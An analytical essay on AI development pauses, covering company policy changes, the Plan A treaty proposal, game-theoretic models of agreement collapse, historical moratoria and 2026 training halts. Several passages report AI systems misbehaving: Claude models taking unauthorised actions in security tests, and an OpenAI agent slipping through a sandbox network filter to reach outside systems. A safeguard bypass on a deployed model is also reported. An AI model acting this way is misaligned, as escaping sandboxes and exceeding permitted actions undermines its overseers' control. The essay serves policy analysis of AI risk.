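In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. One executive told TIME that such commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

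Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It could not tell clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, but stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies had ended. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. And one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest protections, such as security against the most capable national intelligence agencies.

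Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but some of its commitments still apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

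Anthropic has slowed down several times. In June it said that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, while OpenAI said that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Later that summer Anthropic stopped some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such decisions were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

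In November Anthropic went further. It introduced a 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next one, and it delayed pretraining, the first stage of its next training run, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

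Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the companies are so close together. In Lifland's model, however, the company loses only two or three days of progress. Keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period would have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic can therefore take both measures without giving up much of its position. Its share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have punished it for a short delay. That is little evidence of how they would react to a year-long pause.

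### If a less careful developer leads on resumption

Suppose a careful company pauses for a year on its own, learns nothing and resumes behind a rival that takes fewer precautions. The rival now has the strongest model and decides how to test it and when to release it. It may also have won the customers, revenue and staff that the careful company needs to recover. If the strongest model behaves alarmingly, the careful company can no longer hold it back.

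The careful company would lose influence as well. Amodei believes Anthropic improves the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. Amodei says this works better when Anthropic is in the lead, though it still works to some extent when it is behind. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

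A pause that binds everyone avoids much of this problem, because the careful company's rivals have to stop too. But it preserves that company's lead only if every company has to stop where it is. If a government instead caps training runs at the size of the largest one so far, the leader can't train anything larger, while its rivals can scale up to the cap and copy its methods along the way. After two years several companies might have caught up, and some of them might take fewer precautions than the original leader. A halt to all capability research would preserve the gaps better. A treaty between countries raises a similar worry about rivals catching up.

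Others doubt that it matters much which company leads. Mowshowitz considers even the highest standards in Amodei's race "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a careful leader gives the world limited protection, while its efforts to stay ahead push its rivals to go faster. Careless developers also have their own reasons to avoid losing control of their AI, and they can adopt safety methods that others publish. Anthropic's record in 2026 supports both sides. The company slowed down when it did not have to, but its models took unauthorised actions, and it went on building stronger ones.

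The harm from a change of leader depends on how likely the pause is to cause it and how much more dangerous the new leader would be. Suppose a unilateral pause doubles the chance that a careless company leads, from 30 to 60 per cent. If the probability of catastrophe is 40 per cent under a careful leader and 50 per cent under a careless one, the pause adds three percentage points of risk. If those two probabilities differ by only one point, the pause adds 0.3 points.

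A careful developer can't reduce the risk by much without alignment methods that work. If it has none, the main thing it can do better than a careless rival is refuse to build the most dangerous systems, and that protects the world only if the rival also stops or is too far behind to build them soon. This is a problem for people who expect alignment to remain unsolved but oppose a unilateral pause because it would hand the lead to careless companies.

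## How agreements to pause can break down

An agreement to pause addresses the main objection to pausing alone, which is that the leader would lose ground to its rival. But both sides can keep accumulating chips and algorithms during the pause. If the agreement then collapses, they start racing at the same time, with far more compute than before and probably less trust.

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. The project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every field) from 2030 to 2040. Companies first build systems as good as top human experts. In 2035 the governments stop the development of more capable systems for five years so that the existing ones can help solve alignment.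 Compute grows throughout, partly because extra chips let developers choose safer methods that need more computation.

*AI 2040 Plan A* also considers shutting down frontier development altogether but does not recommend it because the agreement would likely be unstable, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a complete pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and that the race might then resume in a worse political climate.

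Arms control agreements have broken down before. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) mentions New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons but was suspended in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish the work on alignment before the deal fails. If the work doesn't succeed or the deal fails first, Plan A becomes a delay-only pause on a very large scale.

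### What a collapse would release

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. Plan A prevents an explosion by holding back software, but it keeps adding chips that would speed one up. Davidson compares this growing stock of compute to firewood piled up inside a city while a fire burns at the gates.

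His calculation starts with the plan's own figures. The world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100 times in total, and then more slowly, by another factor of 100, by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two factors of ten, so a collapse in 2033 would make the explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. A collapse in 2040, after four factors of ten, would make it about 600 times faster.

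The result depends heavily on how much faster research goes with extra compute. Under Gan's weaker assumption from the earlier sections, ten times the compute makes research only 3.2 times faster. The table shows the result under both assumptions for an explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year.

| Effect of ten times the compute | Length after a collapse in 2033 | Length after a collapse in 2040 |
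|---|---|---|
| Research 5 times faster | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Research 3.2 times faster | 37 days | 4 days |

Even the longer times may be too short. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that research depends on more than compute. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips don't make the result arrive sooner. To fit a year of progress into a day, developers would have to get around every such delay at once, with no time to check whether their shortcuts worked. The 600-fold figure is therefore best read as an upper limit. But even a tenfold speed-up would cut an 18-month takeoff to less than two months, and governments could do little in that time.

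If a country left the Plan A deal, forbidden algorithms would add to the jump in its AI capabilities. Under Plan A, companies may look for new algorithms but must publish them, and a group of governments called the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Because the forbidden ones remain public, the country could start using all of them almost immediately, and its AI might improve sharply before it built any new chips.

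More countries and companies could also take part, because Plan A spreads compute and knowledge during the 2030s. Davidson expects a growing number of projects to become capable of a dangerously fast explosion, and each would have a reason to go first if it feared that another was about to. China would gain most, going from about a tenth as much compute as the United States before the deal to more than half as much by 2040, along with the same algorithms. If the deal failed, an American government that had signed it to avoid losing its lead in a race might have no lead left to use.

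Without a deal, the world would acquire most of this compute anyway, but the intelligence explosion would probably come first, around 2030, on a much smaller stock of chips. With a pause, the compute would build up before the intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks this does little harm if catastrophe was almost certain without a deal, but a lot of harm if AI would otherwise have advanced slowly. He is still sympathetic to Plan A, and thinks it lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance that China ends up dominant.

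### The threat to destroy new data centres

Plan A acknowledges this problem and proposes making the new compute easy to destroy. American companies would build nearly all their data centres in Mongolia, where China could quickly attack them, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If either country caught the other cheating, it could destroy the other's data centres and withhold permission. Each country would keep a protected reserve of compute about as large as its stock before the deal, so both would return roughly to where they had started.

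For this to work, each government must detect a violation reliably and act on it at once. Davidson doubts that either is easy when the other side is trying hard to hide its work. A delay of several days could be too long if the intelligence explosion lasts only a week or two. The cheater might also save its new models before losing its computers, which would put it ahead at the start of the next race.

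A third power would complicate the arrangement. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and the rest only within reach of China. The United States would then need China's help to stop Europe.

Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out its threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops countries from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a cheater. If the United States broke the deal in 2040, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its data centres and join the race. Destruction would leave China with only its small reserve, a tenth the size of the American one. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which might by then make up most of the physical economy, because a country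 that kept them could rebuild quickly.

Leaders would therefore have to believe very firmly that a fast intelligence explosion threatened everyone, including the country that started it. They might believe this when they signed the agreement, but presidents change and public support can fade. Davidson suggests that governments could instead program highly reliable AI systems to destroy a cheater's data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove the risk that leaders hesitate, but it requires AI that people can trust with a decision to attack another country, which nobody would have if the pause had failed to solve alignment.

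A separate critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that a dangerous AI project would be harder to identify than a missile launch. Both sides know that radar can detect missiles in the air, but experts would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and they often disagree. A government might also threaten to destroy compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on chips than America's, China could gain by destroying everyone's compute.

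According to the same critique, Plan A has no procedure for settling ordinary disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a promising discovery in 2031 about AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten until Xi agrees that both countries will ban it. In a reply to the critique, a member of the Plan A team said that they would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. A loose arrangement may be an improvement while it works, but if every serious disagreement has to go to two leaders who can wreck each other's economies, a ten-year deal gives them many chances to fail.

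### How growing compute wears an agreement down

The agreement could also fail without a dispute, because cheating becomes more tempting as compute grows. Gan studies this in a model where two countries, the leader and the follower from the previous section, agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research.

If the follower secretly resumes AI development, the leader has until the follower catches up to discover this and respond. Gan calls this time the response window. It is the same as the catch-up time in the previous section, so it shrinks as the follower's stock of chips grows, even while both sides honor the pause.

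Each country compares four outcomes, to which Gan assigns the following values:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other side does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side advances | 0.6 |

These values are based on the assumption that survival is worth 1 to governments and control over AI is worth 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks away. The assumed probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Racing is also assumed to cost more than waiting.

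Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race. With inspections, a country that cheats may be found out, and the other then restarts its own programme. Let m be the average number of discoveries per month and w the response window. The chance that a cheater escapes discovery within the window is e^(−mw). A country gains nothing by cheating if:

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

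This holds when m × w is at least 0.383. At that threshold, inspectors catch a cheater in time in only 32 per cent of cases, but that is enough to deter cheating because a cheater's payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0 if caught.

Inspections also take money and effort. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 × m, where m is the level of inspection. Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. To deter cheating at that level, the response window must be at least 0.383/m, or about 6.9 months. The window falls below that length at month 18.9.

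| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough inspection | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would be better off racing (1.0) than paying for the inspections (0.70). So an agreement can end even if nobody has cheated and neither country's AI has improved.

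One way negotiators could make a pause last longer is to require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and to verify that it does. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. If the 10 per cent risk in the game falls by the same proportion, to 6.8 per cent, cooperation is worth more to both countries and they can sustain it until month 25.5.

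Halving the cost of inspection extends cooperation to month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up. If the cost doubles, the countries never reach an agreement. Slow responses also shorten cooperation, which fails at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating.

The cost of inspection therefore matters. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the two countries could verify an agreement without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That would make verification available sooner and perhaps cheaper. However, governments may dislike opening their most valuable laboratories to a rival, and Gan counts only the resources that inspection uses, not the information it reveals.

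Plan A's halt lasts five years, well past any of these dates, but its compute grows more slowly at that stage. In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, so it has grown about ninefold by month 18.9. Under Plan A, compute grows roughly 1.6-fold a year after 2034, so a ninefold increase would take almost five years. If nothing else differed, the agreement might last just about long enough.

But the two countries would also be much more alike under Plan A, which makes cooperation harder. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so an agreement can start only if inspection costs less than Gan's standard assumption. If the two countries have equal compute and equally capable AI, the prospects for cooperation depend on how large a secret lead must be to decide the contest. Gan finds that cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a year's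 progress is decisive, and is impossible if six months' progress is enough.

The 18.9-month figure depends heavily on the values and the inspection cost, which Gan chose for illustration, so it is not a forecast. When Gan instead uses the risks from the simulations (about 2 per cent for a 36-month pause and 80 per cent for a race), racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than respond, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Davidson has the same doubt about destroying data centres, because a punishment may hurt the country imposing it too much for anyone to believe the country would carry it out.

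The game also assumes that being overtaken means losing, but the leader in Gan's simulation can still finish first after a 36-month halt. A leader that knew this might tolerate a shorter window. But inspection just strong enough to deter a calculating government would miss two thirds of the attempts by a government that miscalculated or took the gamble anyway. To catch 90 per cent of them at the start of the pause, the countries would need about six times as much inspection, which would cost more than three times what the agreement is worth to them.

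As long as compute grows and the AI stays frozen, each side has less and less time to react, though the timing is less certain than the trend. Governments could allow for this by tightening inspections every year, or by scheduling an orderly restart before the time to react gets too short. They could also stop the growth of compute.

### Freezing hardware and advancing through software

Davidson leans towards an alternative to Plan A in which governments ban new AI chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Unused chips would not accumulate, so a collapse of the agreement would cause a much smaller jump in AI capabilities. Neither country would have to place its economy within reach of the other's weapons. Because the supply of chips would stop growing, a secret programme started in the third year would have little more compute than one started in the first.

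One serious drawback of Davidson's proposal is that developers with little compute may have to use smaller models that reason in long strings of numbers, which nobody can read. With plenty of compute, they can use very large models that write out their reasoning in words, which people can read and check. Davidson calls this safety advantage of extra compute "a big deal", although he thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align models whose reasoning is unreadable.

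A secret project can also obtain algorithms more easily than chips, because copying an idea doesn't require a factory. How much such a project matters depends on how much compute everyone else has. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter little beside the enormous legal data centres of Plan A, but it might give its owner a real advantage if governments had frozen or dismantled the legal data centres.

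Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he prefers to start with software because governments could change course later. If they found that they needed more compute, they could build it, though slowly. If they started with hardware and then found that they couldn't verify its use or destroy it quickly, they would have to give up data centres and factories worth enormous sums, which few would agree to do. This is a good argument for anyone who takes the chance of collapse seriously, because starting with software leaves less to regret if the deal fails early.

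A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a similar variant, in which heavy restrictions on compute slow algorithmic progress without stopping it, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. That seems optimistic given how uncertain the estimates of algorithmic progress are, and the governments would have to maintain the agreement throughout.

### How likely a collapse is

*Plan A* puts the chance that its proposed agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 50 per cent. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* quotes the more exact figure of 48 per cent. One *Plan A* author separately estimates a 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement's members or comes close enough to force them to respond.

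If the risk of collapse were the same every year, 48 per cent over ten years would mean about 6 per cent a year. A two-year pause would then have a 12 per cent chance of collapsing, a five-year halt 28 per cent and a 30-year shutdown 86 per cent. The real risk probably varies with elections, wars and the state of technology. If Gan is right about shrinking response windows, the risk also rises for as long as compute keeps growing. Late collapses would then be more likely than these figures suggest, and they would also release the most compute.

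Covert projects are a slower danger. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculates that a country using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Such a project would therefore pose little threat to an agreement of a few years but a serious one to an agreement lasting several decades.

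Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. Even the people who proposed Plan A give it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. This is a strong reason not to count on the deal, but it doesn't show whether a deal that collapses is worse than no deal.

Whether signing an agreement lowers the total risk of catastrophe depends partly on the risk after a collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of catastrophe is 50 per cent without an agreement and that an agreement has a 48 per cent chance of collapsing. If the risk falls to 20 per cent when the agreement holds, signing it lowers the total risk unless a collapse leads to catastrophe more than 82 per cent of the time. If safety research achieves little and the risk falls only to 45 per cent, signing raises the total risk once the risk after a collapse exceeds about 55 per cent. So an agreement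 that is likely to produce good safety research can lower the total risk despite a high chance of collapse, but one that only delays development can do so only if a collapse adds little risk.

Rough estimates by one Plan A author support the same conclusion. They give the world a 95 per cent chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50 per cent if they only impose harsh compute caps for the same period, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. The author accepts that a badly run slowdown can leave the world worse off, through wasted political support, a lost lead or a larger stock of compute, but still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none. The estimates are personal judgments, and none of them covers a deal that collapses halfway.

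### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Rival powers have paused the development of a dangerous technology and then abandoned the pause. In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each made its own promise to stop, and no inspectors checked whether the promises were kept. All three had hurried to finish tests before the deadline, and the world total for 1958 reached 116, about twice the 1957 figure.

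The pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years, but the commitment to it weakened much sooner. Negotiators could not agree on inspections to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he did not resume it. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and relations became much worse. In the summer of 1961 the two sides confronted each other over Berlin.

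On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It must have been preparing for months while the talks continued. By the end of the year it had carried out nearly 60 tests, including the largest human-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks, but it needed almost eight months to begin a new series of atmospheric tests. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

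Critics of a pause in AI fear a similar outcome. The side that had prepared resumed testing first, with almost no warning, and its rival took a long time to respond fully. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections, and argued that a free country could not keep its best scientists waiting for a test that might never happen. The country that most sincerely believes in a pause may therefore be the least prepared for its end.

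The four-year total is less alarming than the record year. From 1959 to 1962 the nuclear powers carried out about 250 tests, or a little over 60 a year, which is slightly more than the 55 in 1957 and about half the number in 1958. After the moratorium ended, they roughly made up for the tests they had missed, assuming they would have continued at the 1957 rate. In the terms used earlier for AI, they caught up with the old trend but did not go far beyond it. Their laboratories had kept working on designs during the pause, much as AI companies would keep improving algorithms under a cap on training.

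The failed pause did not prevent a better agreement. In August 1963, less than two years after the Soviet tests, the same three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which avoided the dispute about inspections because each country could check compliance from outside the others' territory. The treaty remains in force, but France and China did not sign it, and the signatories moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons for decades.

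It is hard to say how much the moratorium helped. It showed that the nuclear powers could stop testing, and the Geneva talks identified what they could verify. In 1959 the United States began a large research programme on detecting explosions, which improved verification in later years. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments into cooperating, and fallout from the renewed tests added to public pressure for a ban. They might have signed a similar treaty without the pause.

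For AI, the case supports a narrow agreement that each side can check over a broad one that depends on trust. It also suggests that rivals can negotiate again after one of them has walked out. But the United States and the Soviet Union could do so because the new tests, though harmful, did not start a war or leave their leaders unable to decide what happened next. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had 23 months between the first Soviet test and the treaty. If Plan A collapsed in 2033 and set off the explosion Davidson describes, governments would have between two and five weeks.

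## Whether a failed pause weakens later demands for caution

After the nuclear test moratorium collapsed, President Kennedy ruled out another one without inspections. Critics of an AI pause expect a similar reaction even if no rival cheats. A pause costs companies and their customers a great deal, and if it works as intended, no catastrophe happens while it lasts. If researchers also fail to find a way to make more capable AI safe, voters and officials may conclude that the danger was imaginary or that pausing does nothing about it. Governments could then refuse another halt a few years later, even if researchers had much better evidence that a particular system was dangerous.

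People might refuse a second pause because they no longer believe the warning. Even if they believe it, the politicians who fought for the first pause may have no influence or patience left for another. One party may also have made opposition to pauses part of its identity, so that new evidence hardly matters. Polls can detect lost belief and party division, but exhausted political will shows up only in what governments and companies do.

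People who warn about AI can also lose credibility if there is no pause. Thousands signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for one, but the companies did not pause and no catastrophe followed, so critics can call the letter a false alarm. Yet by 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace. The loss of credibility from a failed pause therefore has to be compared with the loss from an unheeded warning.

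### How much a quiet pause proves

People who ask for a pause predict what will happen if developers build more capable systems. Developers don't build those systems during the pause, so the prediction goes untested.

Gan's scenario gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI is as dangerous as in that scenario, where a takeoff at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, or that it is harmless. Waiting for a year with the AI that exists at the start adds a cumulative hazard of only 0.028. Even in the dangerous world, then, the year passes quietly 97.2 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule:

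P(dangerous, given a quiet year) = (0.5 × 0.972) / (0.5 × 0.972 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.493

The quiet year should lower this person's belief in the danger from 50 per cent to 49.3 per cent. If developers had gone through the whole takeoff period without a disaster, the belief should fall to 20 per cent.

But a year of failed research is also evidence that alignment is very hard. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be manageable or very hard, and that a year's pause has a 60 per cent chance of solving it if it is manageable and a 5 per cent chance if it is very hard. The overall chance of success is then 32.5 per cent. If the year fails, the probability that alignment is very hard rises from 50 to 70 per cent, and the chance that another such year would succeed falls to 21 per cent. The complaint that the pause didn't work therefore has some merit, and a careful observer would expect less from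 a second pause of the same kind. But that observer would also worry more about AI than before, rather than conclude that the danger has gone away.

A period without disasters is much stronger evidence against the warning that prompted a pause if only one company or country paused. If a rival builds the feared systems in the meantime and nothing goes wrong, the warning was probably exaggerated, and the people who gave it deserve to lose some credibility.

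People don't usually reason carefully about disasters that fail to happen. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people unharmed by earlier storms tended to take fewer precautions against the next one, even when they had only been lucky. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people relax if they see the escape as a disaster that didn't occur, but take more care if they see it as one that almost did. The public can remember a frightening incident that led to a pause, but a pause based on a forecast has no such incident, and its drawbacks are much easier to see than its benefits.

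### What tornado and hurricane warnings show

Weather forecasters have worried for decades that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. No tornado follows about three quarters of American tornado warnings. This share varies from place to place, so researchers can test whether people come to more harm where false alarms are more common.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. But casualty records don't show whether people ignored the warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the data missed.

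Surveys conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on tornado warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found no such relationship. Its respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Both studies found that people have little idea how often their local warnings are wrong, which makes it harder to explain Simmons and Sutter's result as a conscious loss of trust.

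An evacuation order resembles an AI pause more closely than a tornado warning does, because obeying it is expensive. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter studied coastal South Carolina after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the state in 1996 but struck North Carolina instead. They found that the false alarm for Bertha had little influence on whether residents left for Fran.

The experiment in LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) may be more useful to anyone planning a pause. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high false-alarm rates made their decisions worse, but modestly lowering the rate made no significant difference. When the advice included the probability of frost, participants followed it more often and made better decisions.

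These studies suggest that false alarms can do harm but that one or two rarely destroy trust. None closely matches an AI pause. Tornado warnings are right often enough that people learn to heed them, but warnings of a catastrophe that ends human control can't build a record like that. Residents also know afterwards that the tornado didn't come, but after a pause nobody knows what the unbuilt system would have done. And only a few officials and executives decide whether to pause. Their advisers can explain the difference between a false alarm and an untested warning, though lobbyists have good reason to obscure it.

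### Two moratoria in biology

Biologists have twice halted research because of what it might lead to, and both times they started again without settling how dangerous it was.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, for example, might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the halt with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. Scientists still didn't know whether the experiments were dangerous, but they had agreed on how to contain them, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria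 that could barely survive outside. The guidelines banned the experiments that seemed riskiest.

At first the halt led to more demands for caution. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT in the summer of 1976, just after the NIH guidelines appeared, and members of Congress proposed a series of bills to regulate the field. The bills failed, and from 1978 the NIH gradually loosened its rules. By then researchers had tested some of the feared outcomes and found the risks much lower than they had thought. Belief in the warning fell mainly because of these experiments and experience with the work, and the uneventful halt had little to do with it.

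The episode did make some scientists regret speaking out. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the alarm a mistake, and others resented the politicians and activists it had attracted. If experts conclude that a public warning brings them only trouble, they may not issue another. But Berg and another signatory, David Baltimore, joined a call in 2015 to hold off on editing human embryos to produce children, and they took the Asilomar meeting as their model.

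The other halt concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more deadly to learn how it might evolve. Flu researchers had already stopped some of this work voluntarily for a year from January 2012. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. When it lifted the pause in December 2017, it had commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, but experts still disagreed about whether the most dangerous experiments were worth doing. The government had, however, settled on a procedure in which a committee in the Department of Health and Human Services would review proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic virus before the NIH could fund them. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first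 five years, and critics complained that too few reached it.

Later restrictions were stricter. The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, and a year later President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had replaced that policy. The earlier pause had supplied definitions, experts and a precedent, which may have made these restrictions easier to introduce, but the Covid-19 pandemic and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory mattered far more. The subject had also become a party issue by then, which helped the restrictions because the party in power favoured them.

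Inconclusive halts to recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research did not prevent stricter rules later. Regulators loosened the rules on recombinant DNA in response to reassuring experiments and tightened those on gain-of-function research in response to a pandemic. If AI follows the same pattern, incidents after resumption will affect the next demand for caution more than the memory of the pause will. But biologists could study their risk in small experiments, and both halts affected a limited number of laboratories. A pause on frontier AI would hold up an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so more people would resent it.

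### The halts of 2026

AI companies have had a few short halts of their own. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of any. Many researchers mocked the delay as publicity, but OpenAI still held back later models.

OpenAI has interrupted its frontier training twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI acted after a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and after early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.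 The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent assigned to find information got through a gap in the network filter around its test environment and reached a public chatbot. Five days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its newest models, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second halt in three months. The company had resumed training by 24 October, after what Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes as a security overhaul.

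The Anthropic case in June concerned the use of finished models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let it discover software flaws and potentially exploit them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, according to the trade publication GovConWire, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On 30 June it announced that Fable was available again, while Mythos returned only to government-approved American organisations (Associated Press, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, ABC News, 2026).

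None of these halts solved alignment, but each followed a specific fault or threat, and the companies could point to repairs when they resumed. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. After the September escape, it blocked the gap in two separate layers and abandoned the training run involved. Anthropic invited outside researchers to report new ways around its safeguards. Companies would have less to show after a pause that only delayed development, so the 2026 halts put less strain on credibility than such a pause would. If public concern had collapsed even after these halts, the critics would have a strong case.

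### Polls before and after

Public concern about AI did not collapse. The most careful comparison is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed largely the same people twice. The first survey ran in February and March. The second began four days after Anthropic withdrew its models and ended on 19 July, almost three weeks after Fable returned. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65.4 to 67.9 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so opinion may not have changed, but a large fall is very unlikely.

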